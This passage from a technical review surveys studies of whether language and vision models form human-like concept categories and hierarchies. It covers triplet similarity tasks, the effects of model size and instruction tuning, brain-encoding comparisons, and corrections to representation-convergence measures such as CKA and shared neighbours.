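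Imel and Zaslavsky also had 39 models name 330 colours. Many made fewer distinctions than English speakers do. Larger instruction-tuned models tended to make more distinctions and match English more closely, with Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 coming closest, but Llama 3.3 70B did poorly despite its size. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, agreement with English improved slightly during pretraining and much more during instruction tuning, so a comparison of base models could miss much of the effect. These results support the idea that models over-compress, but suggest that it applies mainly to smaller ones.

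### When the categories form during training

Shani and colleagues also followed one decoder, OLMo-7B, through 57 checkpoints, from step 1,000 (about 4 billion tokens) to step 557,000 (about 2.5 trillion). Its agreement with human categories rose quickly at first, then more slowly. According to the paper, agreement reached 80% of its final value within about the first 10% of training. However, the paper summarizes the trend with six checkpoints, and the second, at step 101,000, is 18% of the way through training.

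Over the rest of training, the peak AMI moved from about layer 29 to layer 23, which the researchers interpret as a reorganization for efficiency. Other measures, including how many directions the vectors effectively use and how sparse the model's attention is, also changed quickly and then slowly.

The early rise fits the evidence from Pythia, where probes could decode broad WordNet categories after 1 to 3 billion tokens. OLMo's first checkpoint comes after that point, so much of the initial learning may have happened before the series begins. The shift between layers is harder to interpret because the full series of checkpoints is noisy, and if several neighbouring layers have nearly the same AMI, small fluctuations can move the maximum a long way. The researchers also did not test whether the model relies on layer 23 for categories, for example by editing the vectors there.

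*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of compression, found two phases in the training of a related model, OLMo2 7B. It estimated how much information the model's vectors carry about the input text and about the text that follows. Both amounts increased at first. The model then slowly discarded information about the input that didn't help to predict what came next. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters compressed little in this later phase.

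This could be a real effect of size, but it concerns tokens and short phrases, not categories of objects. A model could lose the spelling of "robin" and keep all its information about robins. Conklin and colleagues also found that models closer to the theoretical optimum did better on six benchmarks, while Shani and colleagues did not find this with their own score. Both measures are called compression, but they evidently measure different properties.

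### Concepts elicited by a description

A short sentence such as "This is a bat." does little to elicit a model's knowledge of the concept. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, instead gave models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. The prompt began with a few descriptions of other things, each paired with the right word. The researchers took the vector from which the model was about to produce its answer, so the vector represents the concept before the word appears.

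LLaMA3-70B named the right object 80% of the time with one example in the prompt and 89% of the time with 24. The examples did more than show the format. In one test, the prompt paired the description being tested with a wrong label, such as a random string. The model repeated the wrong label when this was the only example, but it gave the right word more often as the researchers added correct examples for other objects.

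Xu and colleagues used the resulting vectors to classify objects by comparing each object's vector with a prototype of each category. This method put 90.6% of objects in the right human category. Its accuracy was 77.9% with fixed word vectors from FastText, a successor of word2vec, and 85.1% with vectors for individual word senses. These results contrast with Shani and colleagues' finding that old word vectors nearly match modern language models.

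The 90.6% isn't comparable with an AMI of 0.55, because Xu and colleagues gave their classifier the categories, whereas k-means works without them. The descriptions may also partly reveal the category, since a definition of a robin is likely to contain the word "bird" or the name of another bird. An average of the word vectors in each description would be a useful baseline, because it would contain the same clues.

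The vectors also captured differences within categories. For 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as the speed of animals, Xu and colleagues compared positions in the model's space with human ratings. The median correlation was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 were above 0.5. The weakest was for clothing rated by age. People rated particular features rather than typicality, so these results don't contradict the low correlations above. But they make it unlikely that LLaMA3-70B lacks detailed information about category members. More likely, the similarity between two isolated words is a poor measure of that information. In a separate test, the model's vectors were better than word vectors at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out.

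Xu and colleagues ran the naming task on 66 other models. Larger models generally did better and made better use of the examples, whereas the trend in English AMI was flat. Part of the difference is that the naming task requires a model to read a definition and learn from the prompt. Both abilities improve with size, for reasons that may have nothing to do with how a model arranges its concepts. The 67 models also differ in training data.

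### A single level of the hierarchy

All these tests use flat lists of categories. AMI measures whether a model groups birds together, but not whether it places birds nearer to fish than to furniture. A model could get a perfect score with no higher branches and no distinctions below the level of the items, such as between kinds of dog. If the co-occurrence theory is right, small and large models should be most alike in broad groups like Rosch's, and any benefit of size should appear lower in the hierarchy.

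Pedrotti and colleagues studied more specific categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers and a set of language models to name kinds of 187 everyday things, such as pasta or dogs. They checked whether each answer was a real expression by looking it up in a large collection of Italian text. For Llama 3.1 70B, 82% of answers were valid, compared with 62% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 67% for the 3-billion Llama 3.2. Among Mistral's models, the share rose from 53% at 7 billion parameters to 69% at 12 billion and 74% for Mixtral, which combines eight sets of 7-billion-scale components.

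The largest Llama's errors were often plausible extensions of a pattern. For example, it invented a "red California fir" from the real names "red fir" and "Douglas fir". If a model invents kinds this way, counting the concepts it names would overstate the depth of its hierarchy. Larger models usually invented fewer kinds, but agreement with the Italian speakers remained low overall.

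## Similarity judgements by people and by models of different sizes

Similarity judgements can test several levels of a hierarchy at once, unlike flat lists of categories. Studies that compare people's judgements with language models seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Larger models often give more human-like answers to questions about similarity, but the similarities between their internal vectors mostly don't become more human-like.

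### The triplet task and THINGS

Asking people to rate similarity on a numerical scale works poorly because different people use the scale differently. In a triplet task, a participant sees three items and picks the odd one out, which identifies the other two as the most similar pair. In the anchored version, the participant picks which of two items is more similar to a third.

The largest collection of these judgements uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with photographs. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people online. That is less than 0.5% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, so they filled the gaps with a model of how people choose. It gives each object a vector $x$ whose entries are all zero or positive, and predicts that people will treat $i$ and $j$ as the most similar pair with probability

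$$\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot x_j)}{\exp(x_i\cdot x_j)+\exp(x_i\cdot x_k)+\exp(x_j\cdot x_k)}$$

The fitted vectors have 66 entries, which correspond to qualities such as "metallic".

Suppose each concept has two entries, "animal" and "flies", with robin as (1, 1), penguin as (1, 0) and aeroplane as (0, 1). The dot product is 1 for robin and penguin, 1 for robin and aeroplane, and 0 for penguin and aeroplane. The formula then predicts that 42% of people will pick the aeroplane as the odd one out, 42% the penguin and 16% the robin, so no model could match more than 42% of the answers. People disagree about many real triplets too, so even a perfect model could match only about two-thirds of the THINGS judgements. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 68.74%, compared with a third for guessing.

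### Instruction tuning and size in 77 models

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gave the anchored task to 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. The study used 128 of the THINGS objects, such as "lion", "banjo" and "taxi", and asked each model 35,000 questions about random triplets. From the answers, the researchers built a 30-dimensional map for each model that placed objects it judged similar close together. They estimated that a reliable map needs about $128 \times 30 \times \log_2 128$ answers, or 26,900.

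The orientation and scale of such a map are arbitrary. Procrustes analysis therefore shifts, rotates and rescales the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible. The score is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \|h_i-m_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|h_i\|^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the position of object $i$ in the human map, measured from the centre, and $m_i$ is its position in the fitted model map. Identical maps score 1. Unrelated maps score above 0, because some rotation always gives a partial fit. Two random clouds of 128 points, spread evenly in 30 dimensions, would score about 0.17. The human map is less evenly spread, which lowers this figure, but scores near 0.1 could still be mostly chance (the problem that null calibration addresses).

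Taken alone, parameter count had a correlation of 0.45 with the score, the amount of training text 0.33 and width 0.54. These quantities tend to rise together, so Studdiford and colleagues also fitted a regression with all of them at once, allowing each model family its own baseline. The significant effects were:

| Property of the model | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.13 |
| Width inside each layer's feed-forward block | 0.049 |
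| Width of the representation vectors | 0.048 |
| Longest text the model accepts | 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | −0.045 |
| Training on images | −0.102 |

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor. Parameter count had no significant effect of its own. The results for 213 emotion words were similar, with a larger coefficient for instruction tuning (0.235).

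The regression doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because a transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its number of layers times the square of its width. Once the regression includes width, parameter count adds little information except about depth. Some of the widths also look wrong. The paper lists 6,144 for Gemma 2 27B, which has a width of 4,608.

Comparisons within a family are easier to interpret:

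| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Among the tuned Gemma 3 models, the score rose by 0.35 between 270 million and 4 billion parameters, but by only 0.02 between 4 and 27 billion. Size seems to matter up to a few billion parameters and very little after that. The tuned OLMo 2 models level off later, scoring 0.24 at 7 billion parameters, 0.41 at 13 billion and 0.42 at 32 billion. However, the 7-billion model scored 0.36 before the last stage of its post-training, so its final score may be due more to that stage than to its size.

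The base models' low scores probably don't mean that they know little about objects. GPT-J scored lowest, at 0.025, but Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear map could recover most of its predictions about which class an object belongs to. A base model only continues text, so it may not follow a question with a sensible answer. FastText's fixed word vectors, which don't depend on answering questions, agreed with people better than many of the language models did. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models that do much worse on other benchmarks.

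People also judged photographs, whereas the models were given only words. The models matched the human map less well for words with several meanings, such as "bow", and better for objects that people consider typical of their category.

### Better answers from the same internal similarities

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, measured a model's answers and its internal vectors on the same questions. They used 2,539 triplets of words, each judged by at least 17 people, and 32 models with up to about 9 billion parameters. For each triplet they checked which of the two options had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor word inside the model. They also put the question to the instruction-tuned models directly. The scores below are the share of triplets on which each method matched the majority of people:

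| Instruction-tuned model | Internal similarity, best layer | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Guessing would score 0.5, and the average person matched the majority 82% of the time. The smallest Qwen model's vectors scored 0.80, close to the human level, but its answers scored 0.44, no better than chance. Only 4% of its answers were invalid, so answer format doesn't explain the gap. Choosing the best layer raises the vector scores slightly, but not enough to explain it either.

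Instruction tuning also changed the models' internal vectors in some families. Internal similarity rose from 0.66–0.67 in the base Qwen models to 0.78–0.80 after tuning, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 in the Llama models. The benefit of tuning in Studdiford and colleagues' study may therefore come partly from changed representations and partly from better answering.

The triplet in the paper's title shows why closer agreement with people doesn't always mean a better taxonomy. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow", but in every base model the vector for "rat" was closer. WordNet would also place "rat" closer to "cat", since both are mammals and a meow is a sound.

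As models grow, their internal similarities between whole sentences may become slightly less human-like. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, compared nine base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that similarities in the larger models generally matched human ratings slightly less closely. But they used only the last layer, and they note that larger models may encode meaning more strongly in the middle layers. Linhardt and colleagues searched all the layers and found no consistent trend with size.

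Answers don't always improve with size either. E and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images, on 453,642 THINGS triplets:

| Size | Immediate answer | Answer after step-by-step reasoning | After fine-tuning on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The largest model did worst when it had to answer immediately but best when it could reason first. Changing the prompt made a difference of 18 percentage points for this model, far more than any difference between sizes. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is unclear whether it should count as the largest. Fine-tuning on human choices and generated explanations of those choices nearly removed the differences between sizes, but all three models remained well below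 the 68.74% limit.

### Word ratings and brain activity

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, report a clearer benefit of size. They had 20 people and five language models rate 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, including space, animacy, emotion and causality. They then worked out how the dimensions were related for each person and model, for example whether words rated high for emotion were also rated high for socialness. They ranked the models by estimated size, from smallest to largest, as GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Larger models by this ranking were more similar to people, and rank explained 16% of the variation in similarity.

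Hong and colleagues also used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. A speaker told eight stories in the scanner, and 22 listeners later heard the recordings in the same kind of scanner. The researchers estimated the part of the speaker's brain activity that varied with a set of ratings, such as how animate each word is, and used it to predict the listeners' brain activity. They did this separately with the human ratings and with each model's ratings.

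All six sets of ratings predicted the listeners' activity about equally well overall, but they differed in how each dimension's contribution was distributed over brain regions. This pattern was closer to the human one for higher-ranked models, with rank explaining 21% of the variation. The human ratings also captured more of what a higher-ranked model's ratings could predict, with rank explaining 39% of the variation. This overlap increased with rank for eight of the ten dimensions, but not for emotion or causality. In the ratings themselves, the exceptions to the trend with rank were emotion and animacy. Hong and colleagues suggest that text alone gives models too little of the bodily and social experience that shapes emotional meaning.

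This is weak evidence about parameter count. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so the ranking relies on outside estimates, and Hong and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for capability. DeepSeek-v3, second from the bottom of the ranking, tied with GPT-4.1 for the highest overlap. Much of the trend comes from the low scores of GPT-3.5, the oldest model. The 110 data points in the neural regressions are 22 listeners for each of only five models, so the very small p-values make the trend look more certain than it is. The ratings are the models' answers to prompts, and the study did not examine their internal vectors.

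Most other brain studies do use a model's internal vectors. They fit a linear regression that predicts activity at each point in the brain from the model's vectors for the text a person is hearing or reading. Antonello (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, found that predictions improved with the logarithm of model size, by about 15% between 125 million and 30 billion parameters.

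But larger models also have wider vectors, which give the regression more numbers to work with. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 studies, describes how Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each trained model with an untrained one of the same design and width. Any success the untrained model has must come from its architecture and width. When Lin and colleagues counted only what the trained model added, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Several other studies in the review did find a benefit of size, and the reviewers conclude that agreement with the brain tends to increase with scale but that scale doesn't fully explain it. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that 3 billion parameters were enough for a model to match larger ones.

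Studdiford and colleagues compared every model through a 30-dimensional map, so width can't inflate their scores in this way. The small effect of width in their regression needs another explanation, such as less superposition or some other advantage of wider models.

### Teaching vision models the broad categories

Earlier research on image models reached a similar conclusion about size. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared the THINGS judgements with cosine similarities between the vectors in a wide range of vision models. Model size and architecture had essentially no effect on agreement with people, while training data and objective mattered much more. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, had a correlation of only 0.10 with agreement. A linear transformation of a model's vectors, fitted to some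 of the human judgements, improved agreement on objects left out of the fitting. The vectors therefore already contained much of the information needed to match human judgements, but gave it the wrong weight.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a paper in *Nature*, turned this observation into a training method called AligNet:

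1. They fitted such a transformation to one image-and-text model, the "teacher", using the THINGS judgements. The teacher then matched 61.7% of held-out judgements, where the limit was 66.67%.
2. They grouped ImageNet photographs into clusters by their positions in the teacher's transformed space. From these they drew triplets, typically with two images more closely related than the third.
3. The teacher assigned a probability to each possible most-similar pair, and the researchers fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce these probabilities.

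The teacher can label any number of triplets, which avoids the cost of collecting more human judgements.

To test the result, the researchers collected new human judgements, called Levels, at three levels of a hierarchy. Coarse triplets contain images from broadly different categories, fine triplets contain images from the same category, and class-boundary triplets test whether a model can tell where one category ends and another begins. The percentages below are agreement with the majority of people:

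| Level | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The models can exceed the scores in the last column because individuals often disagree with the majority. Scores improved most at the coarse level. The teacher shows the same pattern in the preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), where its coarse score rose from 50.2% to 68.0% and its fine score only from 57.3% to 58.9%. In a control experiment in the preprint, the other models imitated the teacher without the human adjustment. They improved less, so copying a stronger model doesn't explain all of the improvement.

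Vision models were weakest on the broadest distinctions, although the theories of Saxe and of Nava and Wyart predict that models learn these first. That prediction assumes that related items share properties or contexts in the training data, but a classifier trained on separate numbered classes gets no signal that dogs have more in common with fish than with chairs. Before AligNet, one classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them close to other animals.

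A larger model did not fix this. ViT-B and ViT-L are image classifiers of the same design, and ViT-L is the larger. ViT-B had a coarse score of 36.1%, barely above chance. AligNet raised ViT-L's score by a relative 93.5%, and no model exceeded 68.6% afterwards, so ViT-L must have started about as low as ViT-B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that also handles text, scored about as well as the better vision models did before AligNet, or slightly higher.

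The new structure also helped with other tasks. With only one labelled example per class, AligNet improved classification in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

### Why the size trends differ

To answer a triplet question, a language model needs suitable internal similarities and must also understand the question and compare the right words. Small models already have fairly human-like similarities for common words, but seem to fail mostly at using them. This would explain why answers improve quickly up to a few billion parameters and then level off, and why instruction tuning helps so much. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that internal similarity may set an approximate upper limit on how human-like a model's answers can be. Step-by-step reasoning might raise that limit,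 since it lets a model use facts that the individual words' vectors don't emphasize.

Failure to follow the question is less likely to explain Hong and colleagues' trend, because even GPT-3.5 was trained to follow instructions. But the newer models probably had better training data and post-training as well as more parameters, so parameter count could have had only a weak effect on their closer match to people.

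Most of these tests also barely measure knowledge of the finer branches of a hierarchy, where the co-occurrence theory predicts that size should matter most. Of Studdiford and colleagues' 128 objects, 20 are animals and only four are birds (crow, owl, parrot and puffin). Three objects drawn at random are all animals about once in 300 triplets, so roughly 117 of a model's 35,000 questions would involve three animals, and the expected number involving three birds is 0.4. A model could lack any detailed knowledge of birds and still score almost as well. Sorting the triplets by level, as Levels does for photographs, would show whether larger language models do better on the finer distinctions.

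## Whether larger models converge on the same structure

Besides comparing models with people, researchers have compared them with each other to see whether larger models arrange the same items more alike than smaller ones do. Three papers from 2024 to 2026 reach different conclusions, mainly because they measure different kinds of similarity.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks converge on one statistical model of the world, since text and images reflect the same reality. They gave three reasons to expect convergence as models scale up. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions,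 and this tendency may strengthen with size.

They also worked out an idealized case. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Up to a constant, the dot product of its vectors for $i$ and $j$ then approaches the pointwise mutual information of the pair:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

The matrix in Nava and Wyart's theory is closely related to pointwise mutual information (PMI), since $M_{ij} = 2\tanh(\mathrm{PMI}_{ij}/2)$. If pictures and sentences both recorded every event without loss, they would have the same co-occurrence statistics, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities, including any hierarchy. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the networks should agree only partially. Consistent with this, similarity between language and vision models rose when Huh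 and colleagues used more detailed captions.

To measure similarity, they gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each picture, they listed the 10 others with the most similar vectors in the vision model, and did the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

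Here $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the two lists for item $i$, $k$ is their length and $n$ is the number of items. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models. But the score reached only 0.16, so the two lists shared fewer than two of their ten items on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because 61 of the 78 came in two sizes and differed mainly in their training images.

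There is also still no consensus on what the models might be converging on, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes.

### How width and depth raise similarity scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity scores are higher for larger models even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, which affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of how closely the similarities between items in one model match those in another.

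Suppose models of widths $d_1$ and $d_2$ process the same $n$ items. Let $x_{ia}$ be entry $a$ of the first model's vector for item $i$, and $y_{ib}$ entry $b$ of the second model's. The covariance of these two entries is

$$C_{ab} = \frac{1}{n-1}\Big(\sum_i x_{ia}y_{ib} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_{ia}\sum_j y_{jb}\Big)$$

CKA adds up the squares of all these covariances, then divides by a term that depends on how each model's entries vary among themselves.

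Now let the two models be unrelated, with random entries that have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. $C_{ab}$ is then 0 on average, because positive and negative values cancel, but its square can't be negative. Squaring the bracket and averaging gives $n$ from the first sum, $-2$ from the cross term and 1 from the last term, or $n-1$ in total. Dividing by $(n-1)^2$ gives the average square of one covariance, and there are $d_1d_2$ of them:

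$$\mathbb{E}\big[C_{ab}^2\big] = \frac{1}{n-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a,b} C_{ab}^2\Big] = \frac{d_1d_2}{n-1}$$

The normalization in CKA offsets only part of this growth. If the entries are normally distributed and both models have width $d$, the remaining score is about $d/(n+d)$.

Shared neighbours have a much lower baseline. If the models are unrelated, each of the $k$ items on the first list has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being on the second. The expected score is therefore $k/(n-1)$, or 0.0098 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, and width plays no part in it:

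| Width of both models | CKA by chance | Shared neighbours by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.0098 |

Vectors from real models vary mostly along fewer directions than their width allows, so their chance scores for CKA are lower than these. But in two families of vision models, Gröger and colleagues found that the chance score still rose with the combined width of the two models being compared, with a correlation of 0.88. They also proved that if two models do share some structure, widening both while keeping the number of items fixed pushes CKA towards 1, however weak the true similarity is.

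Model depth can also raise the reported similarity. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. Two 10-layer models give 100 comparisons, while a 25-layer and a 40-layer model give 1,000. If the scores were independent and normally distributed around the chance level, the highest would be about 2.5 standard deviations above it with 100 comparisons and 3.2 with 1,000. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score.

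### The permutation correction and what survived it

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by measuring how high a score the same procedure gives when the items no longer match, a method they call null calibration:

1. They compare all pairs of layers and keep the highest score, $T$.
2. They shuffle the captions, so that each picture gets a random one, and search all pairs of layers again. The shuffle is the same for every layer.
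3. They repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold $c$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. They rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

$$T_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{T-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

For example, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25.

They applied this to 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs, using Huh and colleagues' 1,024 pictures and captions. They then correlated the similarity scores with the language models' ranking by performance:

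| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 10 shared neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 100 shared neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in global structure largely disappears, while the convergence in local neighbourhoods is real. The first conclusion is less certain than the second, because a correlation of 0.45 is not zero and two versions of CKA meant to measure the same thing give quite different results. All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on the global measures. Language and vision models therefore share some global structure, but it is unclear whether they share more of it as they improve.

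The correction does little to weaken Huh and colleagues' own evidence, because their main results used shared neighbours and they reported only a very weak trend with CKA. The correction matters more for later studies that relied on CKA, and for anyone who took the hypothesis to mean that whole representations become the same.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether different models place neighbouring inputs at similar distances, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs of inputs. After correction, most pairs of models were no more similar than expected by chance. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the exact distances between them.

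However, this test of distances is weak. The uncorrected scores were all close to 1, which suggests that the measure treated nearly every item as similar only to itself. Any two models would look alike on such a measure, and shuffling the captions would barely change the scores. The lack of a signal may simply mean that the measure discarded the distances it was supposed to compare.

### Shared links and shared distances

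*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison mixed two differences between the measures. Shared neighbours are local and depend only on which items are related, while CKA is global and also depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why one measure keeps its trend and the other loses it.

To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, and they used the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. It always has $n-1$ links, and there is exactly one way to get from any item to any other. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the links in two models' trees, the overlap is

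$$S(X,Y) = \frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

Each tree connects $n$ items with $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible links, so the trees of two unrelated models would share about $2/n$ of their links, or 0.2% for 1,024 items. The tree's links are also where separate clusters first merge in persistent homology, the method Sakata and colleagues used to compare arrangements of concepts.

You et al. repeated the comparison of 12 language and 17 vision models with the same kind of correction. In all 204 language-vision pairs, the two models' trees overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. The overlap also tended to rise with model size, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 within language model families and 0.89 within vision model families. The researchers conclude that relations between items converge globally as well as locally.

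The spanning tree is less global than this suggests. The shortest link from any item to the rest always belongs to the tree, so every item is linked to its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two items, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. Tree overlap should therefore track the share of common neighbours, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. You et al. acknowledge that individual links may be short, but argue that the tree is global because it has to connect everything. A stricter test would score only the links that join large clusters, since local neighbourhoods leave these out.

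They then added distances to both measures. Each shared link counts in full only if the two models give it the same length, relative to the other distances in each model. Otherwise its weight is

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X(i,j) - \log \tilde D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tilde D$ is the rescaled distance and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one model gets a weight of 0.91 if $\tau$ is 1, 0.39 if it is 0.1, and almost nothing if it is 0.01. The correlations between similarity and model size changed as follows:

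| Size of | Measure | Links only | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.1$ | $\tau=0.01$ | $\tau=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language model | Spanning tree | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision model | Neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision model | Spanning tree | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

The trend weakens as the tolerance shrinks, for both neighbours and trees. You et al. found the same pattern when they used cosine similarity instead of distance, when they measured distances along an estimated curved surface, and when they used videos and their captions.

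The tolerance in the last column is so strict that a difference of 0.01% cuts a link's weight by almost two-thirds, which makes the score depend on a few near-exact matches. The column for $\tau=0.1$ is more informative. There the trend with language model size has roughly halved, but the trend with vision model size is still above 0.7. Distances therefore seem to converge, but less than links do.

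### Why a shared spanning tree is not a shared taxonomy

A minimum spanning tree consists of the links that single-linkage clustering uses to build a hierarchy. In this method, every item starts as its own cluster, and each step merges the two clusters with the shortest link between them until only one is left. Sorting the tree's links by length therefore gives the whole hierarchy, from the finest groups to the broadest. However, You and colleagues discard the lengths, and with them the order of the merges.

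Four points show why the order matters. Suppose three models place four animals along a line:

| Model | Robin | Sparrow | Trout | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 4 |

In model A, robin joins sparrow at a distance of 1, trout joins salmon at 1.5, and the birds join the fish at 3. This is the right taxonomy. Model B has the same three links (robin–sparrow, sparrow–trout and trout–salmon), so its overlap with A is a perfect 1. But its shortest link is sparrow–trout, so it first groups a bird with a fish, then adds the robin and finally the salmon:

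```
Models A and C              Model B
├── robin + sparrow         ├── salmon
└── trout + salmon          └── robin + (sparrow + trout)
```

The score can also be too low when two models have the same hierarchy. Model C has the same taxonomy as A, but a link from robin to salmon joins its birds and fish, so it shares only two of A's three links and scores 0.67.

The distance weights from You and colleagues would reveal the difference between A and B, but they would also penalize models that stretch their distances without changing any group. A taxonomy requires an intermediate measure that compares the order in which items come together. One could record the distance at which each pair of items first falls into the same cluster, rank the pairs by that distance, and compare the rankings from two models. A and C would then match perfectly, but B would differ from both. Single linkage tends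 to produce long chains, so it would be worth trying other clustering methods too.

Even then, the data would be a problem, because the items in all three studies are pictures, videos and their captions, not concepts arranged in a tree. Two pictures on Wikipedia can be neighbours because they show the same country or because both are portraits, so two models can have the same neighbours without sharing a taxonomy. They could also share a grouping that is wrong.

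The neighbour lists give a hint about levels of the hierarchy. Ten neighbours out of 1,023 are about 1% of the set. If 1% of the pictures showed birds, a model could fill a robin's list of 10 with other birds without distinguishing any species. A list of 100 corresponds to much broader groups, such as animals. Gröger and colleagues found that the rise in agreement with better language models was clearest for lists of 10, and levelled off among the larger models for lists of 100. This fits the co-occurrence theory, which predicts that models of all sizes share the broad branches and larger ones add finer branches. A set of WordNet concepts with known parents would allow a proper test of that prediction.

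### Concept words in 23 language models

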